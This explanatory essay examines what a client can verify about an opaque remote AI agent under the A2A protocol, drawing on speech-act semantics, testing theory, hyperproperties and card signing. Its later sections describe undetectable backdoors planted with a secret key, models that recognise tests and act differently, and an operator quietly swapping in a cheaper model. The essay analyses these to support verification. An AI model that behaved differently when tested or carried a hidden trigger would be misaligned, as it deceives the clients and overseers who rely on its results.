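# Opaque remote agents: what a client can and cannot verify about an AI agent it does not run

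## What an opaque agent is and what a client would want to check

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model decides what to do next. An opaque agent is one whose operator, the organisation that runs it, keeps its model, tools, memory and reasoning hidden from its users. Companies have begun to let their agents pass work to agents run by other companies, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), a widely supported open standard for such exchanges, treats the remote agent as opaque. This makes it easy to connect two agents whose makers have never met, but the client, which sends the work, has to rely on much that it cannot check directly.

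### The parts of an agent

Most agents have four parts. The model takes in text and produces text. The tools are functions the agent can call, for example to search a database, run code or send an email. The memory holds the record of the job so far, and often a store that lasts from one job to the next. The control loop is ordinary code that connects the other three. It gives the model the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the task and a list of the available tools, then reads the model's output. If the output requests a tool, the loop runs the tool, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. If the output is a final answer, the loop sends it and stops. One request from outside can trigger dozens of these rounds.

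The A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* distinguishes agents from tools. A tool such as a calculator or a weather lookup takes a structured input, returns a structured output and behaves predictably, while an agent plans, combines several tools, keeps track of a long exchange and behaves less predictably. A client can check a calculator fairly well with a few sums whose answers are known, but no comparably short list of tests exists for an agent that reads contracts. An agent's behaviour also depends on all four parts together, so the same model with a different system prompt or set of tools is, for practical purposes, a different agent, though its name and address can stay the same.

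### One task from start to finish

Suppose a company's purchasing agent holds a confidential supply contract and needs a list of the clauses that could hurt the company. It has no legal expertise, but another firm runs a review agent that does this work. In A2A, the purchasing agent is the client and the review agent is the remote agent. *A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of the protocol, divides such an exchange into six stages: discovery, authentication, initiation, execution, an optional interruption, and termination.

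Discovery means fetching the Agent Card, a machine-readable file that is normally at a fixed path on the operator's domain. A client can also get the card from a registry or have it configured in advance (Ghumare 2026, *A2A v1.0*). According to Google Cloud's data format reference, *Package lf.a2a.v1*, the card has fields for the agent's name, description, provider, version number, request addresses, capabilities and login schemes. The card also lists skills with sample requests, which a client uses to choose between agents. Ghumare calls the samples "closer to product copy than to documentation", so clients should probably be cautious about relying on them.

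Next the client logs in. Anyone may read the card, but the address that accepts work normally requires a type of credential named in the card, such as an API key or a token under OAuth 2.0, a common login standard. The purchasing agent then sends a message made of parts, which can be text, files, links or structured data. Here one part is the instruction and another is the contract, so the operator now has the contract.

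The review agent can answer a simple request with a single message. For a longer job it opens a task, which has its own identifier and a state. Version 1.0 of the protocol defines nine states. "Submitted" and "working" mean that the job is under way. "Input required" and "auth required" mean that the agent has paused because it needs more information or further authorisation. "Completed", "failed", "canceled" and "rejected" end the task, and the ninth, "unspecified", exists only because the data format needs a default value. The client can ask for the state at intervals, hold a connection open to receive updates as they occur, or register an address to which the remote agent posts them. It can also ask to cancel the task, though the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* does not guarantee that cancellation will succeed.

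The task ends with an artifact, its output, which in this case is a table of clauses with comments. The finished task accepts no further messages, so a follow-up question starts a new task.

Most of what the purchasing company would like to know happens between "working" and "completed". The control loop may have called the model twice or forty times. It may have searched a legal database or passed half the contract to another agent. As Ghumare points out, A2A does not describe what the remote agent calls inside its own process. The remote agent also reports its own states, so "completed" means only that its software marked the job as done, which it could do even if the model never received the last ten pages.

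### Opaque execution, and the contrast with MCP

The designers left this gap on purpose. The specification lists "Opaque Execution" as a guiding principle, meaning that agents "collaborate based on declared capabilities and exchanged information" and can do so "without needing to share their internal thoughts, plans, or tool implementations". Google's *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Surapaneni, Jha and colleagues, 2025) starts its design principles with a similar idea, that agents should be able to work together even when they "don't share memory, tools and context".

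The "declared capabilities" in the specification are the ones the operator has written into the card, and the client has not yet observed any of them. The phrase "without needing to share" permits secrecy without requiring it. The specification's introduction refers to "potentially opaque" agents, and an operator is free to name its model or publish its system prompt. A client that cannot look inside the agent would still need to check whether such a disclosure is true.

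A2A connects an agent to other agents, while the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024, connects an agent to its tools and data sources. The A2A Project illustrates the difference with a car repair shop run by agents. A customer describes a rattling noise to the shop's manager agent over A2A. The mechanic agent uses MCP to operate the diagnostic scanner and raise the lift, then uses A2A to ask a supplier's agent about a part. In the contract review, the purchasing agent would similarly reach the review agent over A2A. The review agent might reach its legal database over MCP, and the purchasing agent would not see that second connection.

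Lotfi and colleagues see trust as the critical difference between MCP servers and A2A agents. They describe MCP servers, the programs that offer tools, as subordinate and under the full control of the host application, and A2A agents as autonomous peers with a hidden internal state. "Full control" seems too strong for a tool that another company hosts in the cloud, since the client cannot read that company's code either. But the client's own model still chooses every MCP call, and the client can log each request and reply. When a client uses A2A, it hands over a goal, and an agent running on someone else's machines decides how to reach it.

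Google announced A2A on 9 April 2025 with more than fifty partners, and in June the Linux Foundation (2025), a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, took it over. IBM's competing Agent Communication Protocol merged into A2A that August. Version 1.0, the first stable specification, followed on 12 March 2026 and added optional signatures for Agent Cards. In August 2026 A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body under the Linux Foundation that also hosts MCP. Sources differ on the day. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) and Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) are both dated 17 August, while Forkast gives 20 August. More than 150 organisations support the standard, but Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, found only 5 of 22 AI firms using it.

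### Why opacity helps

The most practical argument for opacity is that it keeps the connection between agents simple. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that engineers in supply chains and finance repeatedly found that agents on different software frameworks could not hand work to each other without code written for each pair. Twenty agents make 190 possible pairs. A common protocol removes most of that work, and it can stay small because it leaves out the agents' internals. *What Is the A2A Protocol?*, an engineer's explainer, lists the six things a caller needs to know: what the agent can do, how to talk to it, what it accepts, what it can produce, how to track the work and how to receive the result. A standard that also covered every agent's memory and planning would have to impose one design on all of them or be updated for each new design.

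Opacity also lets an operator improve an agent without requiring changes from its clients. In a post for the protocol's first anniversary, Google describes FoldRun, an agent that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. FoldRun picks one of three prediction models (AlphaFold 2, OpenFold 3 or Boltz-2) based on the molecule, and adjusts its settings based on the confidence of the prediction. A biologist submits a sequence and gets a structure back, without managing huge genetic databases or specialised processors. If a better model comes out, Google can add it behind the same interface, but a client that insisted on fixed internals would not benefit from the upgrade.

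Opacity also protects trade secrets. A review firm's prompts, checklists and choice of tools may be most of what it has to sell, and few firms would join a network that required them to share these with every caller. The A2A Project's introductory page, *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol*, lists preserving opacity among its aims, citing security and intellectual property. IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* adds data privacy, which benefits clients as well. The review agent's memory may contain other customers' contracts, and a client who could see that memory could read them. The purchasing agent is also opaque to the review firm, which does not learn the purchasing company's other suppliers, or the price at which that company would walk away, unless the purchasing agent sends them.

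### What the client gives up

Opacity mostly disadvantages the client. Lotfi and colleagues write that a client has no mechanism to verify what a remote agent does with the task, with the credentials it accumulates or with the artifacts it returns. The client can check some aspects of the artifacts, however. The purchasing agent can confirm by itself that every clause quoted in the table occurs in the contract, and a lawyer can judge whether the flagged clauses are as bad as the comments suggest. Omissions are harder to check, because to find a clause the review agent missed, somebody has to review the contract again, which the company was trying to avoid by sending it out.

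An opaque agent's errors are also hard to diagnose. If the table leaves out a ruinous penalty clause, the model may have been too weak to recognise it, the legal database may have been offline, or the file conversion may have dropped a page. All three failures produce the same table, so the client cannot tell a one-off accident from a fault that will recur with every contract it sends.

The same problem arises outside software. A company that sends a contract to an outside law firm cannot observe the lawyers' reasoning, so it relies on their licences, their professional duties and the possibility of suing them. An agreement with the operator of a review agent can supply some of the same protection, but agents present two further difficulties. An operator can swap the model behind an agent between one request and the next without changing the address, the card or the format of the replies.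 There may also have been no person involved in choosing the agent. The Agentic AI Foundation lists as one of the protocol's advantages that agents can find each other and delegate tasks without a human brokering the handoff, so the purchasing agent might have picked its reviewer a second earlier, based on the reviewer's card.

### Five claims about the review agent

Suppose now that the review agent's card and its operator's published terms contain five claims:

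1. Firm F runs the agent.
2. The agent uses model M.
3. Its only tool is a legal database.
4. It deletes the contract afterwards and shares it with nobody.
5. It finds at least 95% of the unfavourable clauses in a contract.

The card's provider field contains the first claim. The others could go in the card's free-text description or in the terms.

The client needs claim 1 to know whom to hold responsible, but the claim has to be more precise, because Firm F might run the agent on machines rented from a cloud company or resell a third firm's agent under its own name. Claim 2 matters because test results, prices and known weaknesses are tied to named models. A client that wants M because it has read good things about M's work on legal texts would feel cheated if it got a cheaper model under the same name.

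Claims 3 and 4 are largely negative: no other tool, no remaining copy, no other recipient. A single stray call would refute them, but no number of clean observations can prove them, because a violation could have happened unobserved. They also depend on claim 2. If firm F rents model M from another company, the control loop sends the text of the contract to that company when it calls the model. "Shares it with nobody" is then false, possibly without anyone at firm F having meant to mislead. Even the permitted database receives a piece of the contract if the agent searches for a clause by quoting it.

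Claim 5 has a number in it and so looks like the easiest to test. The quantity is what statisticians call recall:

recall = unfavourable clauses found ÷ all unfavourable clauses in the contract

The 95% figure is meaningful only if somebody has decided which clauses count as unfavourable, and the operator has said which sort of contracts it covers and whether it holds for each contract or on average. The client would also want the rate of false alarms, because an agent that flagged every clause would score 100% and be useless. Even an agent that does catch 95% of unfavourable clauses on average could miss some in most contracts. If a contract has twenty unfavourable clauses and the agent has a 95% chance of catching each one, independently of the rest, the chance that it catches all twenty is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. It would miss at least one in nearly two thirds of such contracts.

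The client can ask who made each of the five claims, whether it is true, and whether it stays true while the task runs. Evidence about one of these questions is easy to mistake for evidence about another.

A signature on the Agent Card can show that the card came from the holder of a particular cryptographic key and that nobody has altered it since. If the key belongs to firm F, the client knows that firm F claimed 95%. This has some value because firm F can no longer disown the figure, but the figure may still be exaggerated. To check whether the agent really finds 95% of the clauses, the client needs evidence about the agent itself, such as a trial on contracts whose bad clauses a lawyer has already marked. Such a trial would help test the claim even if nobody knew who had written the card.

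A test shows only how an agent behaved at the time, and the agent may have changed since. FoldRun shows that an operator may have good engineering reasons to vary the model from one request to the next. An operator's claims can also go out of date without any deceit, for example if it changes its model supplier after a client has saved a copy of the agent's card. The agent may even change during a task. Google designed A2A for jobs that can last hours or even days, and a task can pause for further input, with no guarantee that the agent will have the same components when it resumes.

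Claim 4 is mostly about what happens after the task ends. Once the artifact arrives and the state changes to "completed", the client receives nothing more from the exchange, so it can't tell from the exchange whether the contract is still on firm F's disks.

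## What theory says outside observation can establish

Computer scientists debated what one program can verify about another long before language models existed. In the 1990s, several groups designed agent communication languages, standard sets of message types that let programs from different makers ask, answer, offer and refuse. The designers borrowed from speech act theory, a branch of the philosophy of language that treats speaking as a kind of action. *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (2025) illustrates the idea with a soccer match. A referee who calls "foul" creates a foul and changes the state of the game, but a fan who posts the same word online only reports one, perhaps wrongly. An agent language therefore labels each message with the act it performs, and each label needs a definition.

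### The dispute over "inform"

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), an association of companies and universities registered in Geneva, wrote one of the best-known of these languages. Its library defines 22 acts, and "inform" is the one that most of the others build on. FIPA (2002) gave it a precondition, which has to hold before an agent may send the message, and an effect, which is what the sender hopes to achieve. Here i is the sender, j is the receiver, φ is the statement and B means "believes":

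precondition: Bᵢφ ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼφ ∨ Uifⱼφ)

effect: Bⱼφ

The sender must believe φ and must not believe that the receiver already has an opinion about φ, whether firm or tentative. The intended effect is that the receiver also comes to believe φ. FIPA made this definition binding on any agent that uses the act, but left whether the receiver should accept φ to its trust in the sender's sincerity and reliability.

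Suppose the review agent sent its result as a FIPA "inform" message saying "I have reviewed all forty pages". The agent would comply with the standard if it believed this. But the purchasing agent has only the message, which doesn't show whether the review agent believes it.

Wooldridge (1998) turned this into a formal problem in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*. Responding to a 1997 version of the language, which rested on belief in the same way, he asked for definitions under which "an independent observer" could determine whether an agent conforms. In a follow-up, *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language* (1999), he treated the definition of "inform" as a specification for the sender's program. An inspector would try to prove that the program sends φ only when it believes φ. Wooldridge argued that the inspector couldn't do this even with the complete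 program, because nobody knew how to attribute FIPA's kind of belief to a program. Finding a variable named "beliefs" wouldn't be enough, since a programmer can give a variable any name.

His own proposal replaced belief with a notion of knowledge that can be defined in terms of programs. Two states of the whole system are indistinguishable to an agent if the agent's memory and its position in its program are the same in both. The agent knows φ if φ is true in every state it cannot distinguish from the actual one. Suppose the review agent keeps a page counter. If the counter can reach 40 only after all forty pages have gone through the model, an agent whose counter stands at 40 knows, in this sense, that it has processed them all. If a crash during file conversion could also leave the counter at 40, the agent doesn't know this.

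This makes "inform" checkable in principle, but only for someone who has the program and can reason about all its possible runs. Even then, the proof may take too much computation. *Internalising Interaction Protocols as First-Class Programming Elements in Multi Agent Systems* (2017), a thesis on agent programming, reports Wooldridge's further criticism that the computational complexity of such proofs is a "major obstacle". According to the thesis, some agent programming languages ignored the messages' official meanings. A client in A2A is worse off than Wooldridge's inspector because it doesn't have the program.

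### Commitments in place of beliefs

Munindar Singh, a computer scientist at North Carolina State University, made a similar complaint in 1998. *Speech-Act Based Communication in Agent Programming* credits both men with observing that compliance is impossible to determine in general when definitions are based on mental states. *The Civilization Framework* (2026) reduces Singh's critique to the principle that something is not a standard if nobody can test compliance with it.

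Singh's alternative was to define a message by what it publicly commits the sender to. A bidder who raises a hand at an auction has made a bid, whether or not the bidder meant to, and a shopper who presses "submit" has authorised the charge. Singh, in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, built a message language on this principle. He wrote C(x, y, p) for a commitment by x, the debtor, to y, the creditor, that p holds. When x informs y that p, it takes on three commitments:

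- C(x, y, p): p is true.
- C(x, y, xBp): x believes p.
- C(x, G, inform(x, y, p) ⇝ p): x has reason to know p, so that its informing y of p implies p. The creditor here is G, the group within which both agents operate.

The sender therefore still vouches for its belief. Singh conceded that agents in an open environment cannot safely determine whether another agent is sincere, though they may sometimes catch it contradicting itself. The commitment to the truth of p is more useful, since the receiver is entitled to check p for itself and can complain if p is false.

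Many obligations can be checked this way. If a seller promises to hold a price for fourteen days and refuses to sell at that price on the third day, anyone with the two messages and their dates can prove the breach. Nobody needs the seller's source code, which Singh considered a practical advantage because firms could protect their trade secrets. A2A's designers gave much the same reason for opacity a quarter-century later. The review agent could likewise commit to returning the table within an hour, quoting each flagged clause word for word, and charging no more than a fixed fee, and the purchasing agent could check all of this from its own records.

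The commitment view provides no assurance about what happens inside the agent. An agent can break a public commitment without being detected. If firm F promises to delete the contract but keeps a copy, its messages look exactly as they would have if it had kept its word. Singh also noted that an agent may in principle break any commitment. He proposed further commitments to govern what happens then, such as a duty to compensate, but these need a group with rules and a way to enforce them against a debtor that refuses.

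The wording of a promise also matters. In Singh's formalism, promising p means committing that p will *eventually* hold on the path that events actually take. If firm F promises "we delete the contract afterwards", it could still have the file ten years later without having broken its promise, because it might delete it tomorrow. "We delete the contract within 30 days" is a much better commitment, because an auditor who found the file on the thirty-first day could declare a breach.

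Later researchers have mostly sided with Singh. *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination* (2026) reports that many modern approaches define messages by public interaction rather than by belief. The protocols in wide use do neither, however. According to *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025), MCP and A2A accept weak formal semantics in exchange for easy connection over the web. A language model interprets the other side's description of its capabilities, and no logic fixes what the description means. *The Civilization Framework* reports that some recent systems for language-model agents have reintroduced commitments, for example as typed certificates, but objects that even in the most developed of this work the commitments are between agents. That seems to leave open which person or company is responsible when an agent defaults, and a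 purchasing company with a grievance would want its debtor to be firm F rather than the agent.

### How many tests a machine needs

A client that can't rely on an agent's reports about itself can send the agent work and examine the results. Computer scientists developed a theory of how much such testing can prove by studying finite state machines, which have a fixed number of internal states. Each input makes the machine produce an output and move to a state, possibly the one it was already in. A turnstile, for example, has two states, locked and unlocked. A coin unlocks it, and a push lets one person through and locks it again. In *Conformance Testing*, Lee and Yannakakis describe the tester's job as ensuring that an implementation conforms to its design.

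Edward Moore, in *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), showed that no finite experiment can identify a machine about which the experimenter knows nothing. Suppose a turnstile behaves perfectly when an inspector tests it with 500 coins and 500 pushes. A different turnstile, with a hidden counter, might behave identically for 999 coins and then keep the thousandth without unlocking. However long the test, a turnstile with a bigger counter could pass it. This changes if the experimenter knows an upper limit on the machine's number of states, because that also limits the size of the counter, and a long enough test will reach the end of its count.

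Tsun Chow, in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines* (1978), gave a procedure for the case where such a limit exists. The tester has a design with a known number of states and assumes that the real machine has at most e states more. The tester drives the machine into each state of the design, feeds it every possible sequence of up to e + 1 inputs from there, and then adds short sequences that reveal which state it has ended up in. If the machine passes everything, it matches the design. With k possible inputs, the number of tests grows in proportion to

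k^(e + 1)

so each extra state that the tester wants to rule out multiplies the work by k.

A combination lock shows where the exponential comes from. Suppose a box has ten buttons that are supposed to do nothing, but its builder has secretly made it open after a particular sequence of six presses, with any wrong press sending it back to the beginning. A box that really does nothing needs one state, while the rigged box needs six to track the number of correct presses so far (zero to five). So e is 5, and the formula gives 10⁶, or a million sequences, which is also the number of possible six-press codes.

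Each failed attempt rules out one code and gives the tester no information about the others, so 999,700 candidates remain after 300 attempts. If an attempt took one minute, as a small task sent to a review agent might, trying them all would take almost two years. The number of possible codes is far larger for a language model than for ten buttons. A model reads text in units called tokens, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 1.6 × 10²⁸ sequences of six.

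An agent is formally a finite machine, since computers have finite memory, but the limit this sets is too large to be useful, because even one kilobyte of memory can be in 2⁸¹⁹² states. Testers of finite machines also normally assume that the machine doesn't change during testing, and an operator who updates an agent during that time breaks this assumption, even without meaning any harm.

Many of their methods also require a reliable reset, an input that returns the machine to its starting state. Opening a new task in A2A may not fully reset the agent, because the agent may keep memory from one task to the next that the client can't clear. Even a reliable reset has a drawback. *Using a Minimal Number of Resets when Testing* points out that faults involving extra states may show up only in long test sequences, and that resets split a long sequence into shorter ones that may be less likely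 to find them. A client that sends 300 short trial tasks could therefore miss a fault that appears only late in a very long one.

### What a run of clean tests is worth

Most clients would settle for evidence that an agent rarely fails, even if it falls short of proof. They can get this evidence from statistical tests, which don't require a limit on the number of states the agent can have.

Let p be the probability that the agent fails on a task drawn at random from some population of tasks. If the tests are independent draws from that population, the probability that all n of them succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Now look for the failure rate at which a perfect score would be a one-in-twenty fluke:

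(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For n = 300 the exact value is 0.99%, so after 300 tests without a failure the client can put the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at about 1%. An agent that fails more often than that would pass all 300 tests less than 5% of the time. The probability that the agent's failure rate is below the limit isn't necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how reliable the client had reason to think the agent was before the tests.

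The bound also leaves room for rare but serious faults. An agent might go badly wrong on one contract in 10,000, perhaps only those with an unusual clause. The probability that 300 tests all miss this fault is 0.9999³⁰⁰, or about 97%.

| Tests, all passed | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Chance of missing a fault on 1 input in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 97% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 74% |
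| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5% |

If a lawyer needs two hours to mark up each test contract, the 300 tests take 600 hours to prepare and the 30,000 take 60,000, which is more than thirty years of full-time work. A client that sends firm F forty contracts a year probably shouldn't worry about an ordinary one-in-10,000 fault. But if somebody can trigger a fault on purpose, its frequency in ordinary traffic is the wrong measure of the risk.

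Claim 5, the 95% recall figure, is easier to test because 95% is a modest target. If the agent finds 59 unfavourable clauses out of 59, the client can reject a miss rate of 5% or more at the usual confidence level. But an agent that catches exactly 95% has only about a 5% chance of a perfect score, so a test this short would fail most honest agents. In a larger trial of 300 clauses, the agent could miss as many as eight and the result would still support the claim. These numbers hold only if the clauses are roughly independent. If the file conversion drops a page with six unfavourable clauses, the agent misses all six at once, so 300 clauses from ten contracts provide much less information than 300 clauses from 300 contracts.

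Two further assumptions matter more than the sample size. One is that the tests resemble the real work. A bound from tests on 300 short English supply contracts does not apply to a 200-page German lease. The client can make the tests more representative by drawing them from its own past contracts.

The other assumption is that the agent treats tests and real work alike, which the client has much less control over. An agent might handle a request differently because it comes from a new account, because the contract is in a public test set, or because the model detects that it is being tested, an ability experimenters have measured in current models. The client's estimate of the failure rate would then apply only to tasks that look like tests, and more tests of the same kind would make it more precise but no more relevant. An operator could cheat with very simple code, for example by using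 model M for each customer's first hundred tasks and a cheaper model after that.

### Secrecy, deletion and the client's view

Even a complete recording of one run isn't enough to settle a claim of secrecy, so the client's inability to see inside the agent isn't the only obstacle to checking the negative claims, 3 and 4.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) distinguishes trace properties from hyperproperties. A trace is the record of one execution. A trace property is a set of acceptable traces, and a program satisfies it if every trace the program can produce is in the set. "The agent never calls a tool other than the legal database" is a trace property. A single trace shows whether that run obeyed it, and one bad trace refutes the claim. A hyperproperty is a set of trace properties, and a program satisfies it if the complete set of traces the program can produce is one of them.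 To check this, an inspector has to consider the runs together.

Secure information flow is a hyperproperty. A standard version of it, noninterference, requires that two runs with the same public inputs have the same public outputs, even if their secret inputs differ. Suppose that firm F publishes a monthly index of typical late-delivery penalties, and that October's figure is 4%. That month, firm F's agent reviewed the purchasing company's confidential contract, which has a penalty of 10%. The figure of 4% alone can't show whether firm F used the contract to compute the index. The inspector would have to compare the actual run with one that never took place, in which the contract had a penalty of 2%. If the index would still have been 4%, nothing leaked through it. If it would have been 3.9%, something did.

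The gap also affects automatic checking tools. Engineers usually write requirements for these tools in languages called temporal logics. Finkbeiner, Rabe and Sánchez (2013) point out in *A Temporal Logic for Hyperproperties* that standard temporal logics can refer to only one execution at a time and so cannot express noninterference. They extended temporal logic to express it, but a tool that uses their logic needs a model of the program, which firm F's client doesn't have.

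The client can make some comparisons itself. For example, it could send two versions of a contract that differ only in the penalty and see how the replies differ. But a leak would normally go to firm F's other customers or to the supplier of its model, and the client doesn't see those outputs in either run.

Clarkson and Schneider also classify service level agreements as hyperproperties, so whether one contract can refute claim 5 depends on how the claim is worded. "At least 95% of the unfavourable clauses in every contract" is a trace property, and one contract with a recall of 80% refutes it. "At least 95% on average" is a statement about the whole collection of runs. If the client complains about the 80%, firm F can reply that the other contracts made up for it, and the client can't show otherwise because it has seen only its own contracts.

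Deletion is hard to verify for a different reason. An inspector who could watch all of firm F's disks and backups could easily check it in a single run, but the client can't watch them. Suppose firm F returns the table and erases the contract an hour later. If it had instead left the contract on a backup tape, the client's records would be identical, with the same messages, artifact and times. The client can't distinguish the two situations, so by Wooldridge's definition of knowledge it doesn't know that the contract is gone. More computing power doesn't help, because any calculation that starts from the same records gives the same answer.

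A message from firm F confirming the deletion doesn't help by itself either, since firm F could send it whether or not a copy still existed. A receipt would be informative only if something outside firm F's control prevented it from being issued while a copy remained. The client could also learn by accident that firm F broke its promise, for instance if a sentence from the contract turned up in another customer's document.

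### Backdoors that no test can find

A fast enough tester could try all million codes on the combination lock. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed that this approach fails against a certain kind of adversary.

The theorem is about classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories, as a review agent does when it decides whether a clause is unfavourable. It assumes that secure digital signature schemes exist, which cryptographers widely believe and much of internet security already depends on. Under that assumption, a malicious trainer can turn any classifier into a backdoored version. The trainer holds a secret key and can use it to change any input slightly so that the model gives the answer the trainer wants. Nobody without the key can find, with any realistic amount of computation, even one input on which the backdoored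 version and the original give different answers.

The theorem holds even when the tester can query both versions as often as its resources allow and choose each query based on earlier answers. The purchasing company is worse off because it has no clean original for comparison. The backdoored model also scores as well as the original on any test set the tester can assemble, so excellent results on claim 5 do not rule out a backdoor.

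In the contract review, the supplier who drafted the contract might have a motive to use the key. If it got the key from whoever trained the classifier, it could adjust the wording of a ruinous clause so that the agent missed it. The agent would still have marked all 300 of the purchasing company's test contracts correctly, because none contained wording made with the key.

The result shows that such a backdoor is possible, but it is not evidence that any working agent contains one. Planting the backdoor requires a capable attacker who controls the training, and using it requires someone who has the key and can influence the input. The theorem covers black-box testing, so it leaves open what an auditor with white-box access could find. For some narrower classes of models, however, the same researchers proved that even the full weights would not reveal a backdoor. An outside client therefore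 cannot use any set of tests to certify that an agent has no hidden trigger.

### What this leaves of the five claims

Tests of behaviour have almost no bearing on claim 1, that firm F runs the agent. If two companies ran the same software with the same model, they would return the same tables, and a client could not tell from the tables which company had its contract. The claim matters more under the commitment view, because in C(x, y, p) the client must know who x is before it has a debtor for any of the other four claims.

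A client can test claim 2, that the agent uses model M, if it can get access to M from M's maker. It can then compare the agent's answers with M's and use ordinary statistics to judge whether it is getting M or one of the few cheaper models a firm might plausibly substitute, since those models weren't designed to imitate M on every input. Moore's result means the client can't distinguish M from all possible machines, because some other machine could always have given the same answers, but a client rarely needs to. The main weakness of the test is its assumption that the agent treats tests and real work alike.

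The client might, with luck, refute claim 3, that a legal database is the agent's only tool. For example, an agent that quotes that morning's weather report has some other source of information. But if the agent calls a second tool and nothing from that tool reaches the table, the client sees what it would have seen without the call. Claim 4 is the hardest to establish from outside, for the reasons given by the two situations with the backup tape. Claim 5 is the easiest, as long as the client is asking about average performance on ordinary contracts and not about contracts that an adversary has prepared.

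These negative results concern proof and the worst case, but a client is often worried about more ordinary faults. An outdated model, a truncated file or a careless prompt usually causes errors on many inputs, and a few dozen tests will find a fault that affects one contract in ten. The combination lock is a poor model of these faults because nobody designed them to escape detection.

The client can also address both assumptions behind the statistical bound by using real work as the test. Suppose firm F secretly uses a cheaper model on one task in ten, and a lawyer reviewing the result would notice the difference. The purchasing company sends its contracts as usual, waits for the tables to come back, and only then picks 20 of them at random for the lawyer to check. The chance that at least one of the 20 came from the cheaper model is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The checked tasks are themselves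 real work, and the agent couldn't have treated them differently because nobody had chosen them when it did them. If the lawyer finds one done by the cheaper model and firm F has publicly committed to using model M, the firm has a breach to answer for.

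## What the protocol itself lets a client verify

To hold firm F to a broken promise, the purchasing company needs evidence that firm F made the promise. A2A 1.0 gives clients some of this evidence through checks on the connection, the caller and the Agent Card. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* uses MUST, SHOULD and MAY with their fixed meanings from internet standards. Implementers have to follow a MUST, need a good reason to depart from a SHOULD, and can skip a MAY.

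| Check | Who performs it | Strength | What it can show the client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypting the connection (in production) | Both sides | MUST | Outsiders cannot read the traffic |
| Validating the server's certificate | Client | SHOULD | The server belongs to whoever controls the domain |
| Authenticating every request | Remote agent | MUST | Nothing directly, since it identifies the client |
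| Limiting callers to data they may access | Remote agent | MUST | Nothing directly, since it happens on the server |
| Signing the Agent Card | Operator | MAY | Nothing until the client verifies the signature |
| Verifying a signature before trusting the card | Client | SHOULD | The holder of a particular key signed this exact card |

### The connection and the login

HTTPS encrypts connections with Transport Layer Security (TLS). When the purchasing agent connects, the server presents a certificate in which a certificate authority (a company that software makers trust to issue certificates) vouches that a public key belongs to a domain name. The server then proves that it holds the matching private key. If the certificate and the proof are both valid, the purchasing agent has an encrypted connection to whoever controls firm F's domain.

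The protocol requires encryption but only recommends (SHOULD) that the client validate the server's certificate. A client that skips validation could have an encrypted conversation with an impostor. If the client logs in with an API key, it sends the key with each request, so the impostor could also reuse it. Mutual TLS, another login method that a card can name, avoids this second risk because the client proves that it holds a private key without sending it.

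Even a valid certificate gives little information about the company. Many authorities check only that the applicant controls the domain, so a fraudster could get a certificate for a domain that resembles firm F's. The connection also ends at the machine that answers, which can pass the contract on to others. The client can't later use its record of the session to prove to an arbitrator what firm F sent, because both sides hold the session keys and either could have made up the record.

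The login identifies the client to firm F. This helps the client indirectly, because the review agent can use that identity to block other customers from the client's tasks. The specification requires the review agent to check that anyone requesting a task has access to it. The purchasing agent can't see whether this check takes place, but a company with two accounts could use one to request the other's task and see whether the review agent refuses.

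### Signing an Agent Card

A signed Agent Card is evidence that the client can keep and show to others. A2A uses JSON Web Signature, a standard for signing data in JSON, the text format of Agent Cards. A digital signature covers an exact series of bytes, but JSON allows many ways to write the same content. A registry might return the card's fields in a different order, for example, which changes the bytes and not the meaning. The operator therefore has to put the card into a standard form before signing it:

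1. It removes the field for signatures, since a signature cannot cover itself, along with certain fields that only contain default values.
2. It converts the rest to canonical JSON, which puts the fields in alphabetical order, removes unnecessary spaces and fixes the format of numbers and text.
3. It writes a short header with the signing algorithm and an identifier for the key. The header may also contain a web address where clients can find the public key.
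4. It encodes the header and the card, joins them with a full stop and signs the result with its private key.
5. It attaches the header and the signature to the card.

The client repeats the first two steps on the card it received, obtains the public key and checks the signature. If somebody changed "within 30 days" to "within 90 days" after the operator signed, the check fails. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that both toolkits it covers include functions for signing and verifying. But *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for the agent-building framework AG2, describes signing and verifying as independent options that are off by default, and an operator's signature has no effect if the client doesn't verify it.

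Default values are a likely source of mistakes. The canonical form must keep the optional field "streaming" if the operator explicitly set it to its default of "false", but must omit an empty list of extensions. However, the specification's instructions for clients are simply to remove properties with default values. A client that followed only this instruction would remove the streaming field, compute different bytes and reject a genuine card. This mistake would not make it accept a forged card.

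### Whose key it is

After a successful check, the client still has to work out who holds the private key. The header may give an address for the public key, but the signer writes the header. An impostor could sign a card in firm F's name, give the address of his own public key, and pass the check. The flaws that Lotfi and colleagues report in the protocol include a gap in its trust model for signing keys.

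The client could require the key's address to be on firm F's own domain, but it would have to know the right domain, and the signature would be only as trustworthy as that domain's certificate. It would be better to get the key from firm F separately, for instance when the two companies sign their service agreement, and keep it in a store of trusted keys, which the specification permits.

A vendor's guide, *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, recommends a trust policy that specifies which algorithms to allow and what to do when an operator revokes a key. The A2A specification forbids clients to use revoked keys, but its signing rules include no way for clients to find out that a key has been revoked.

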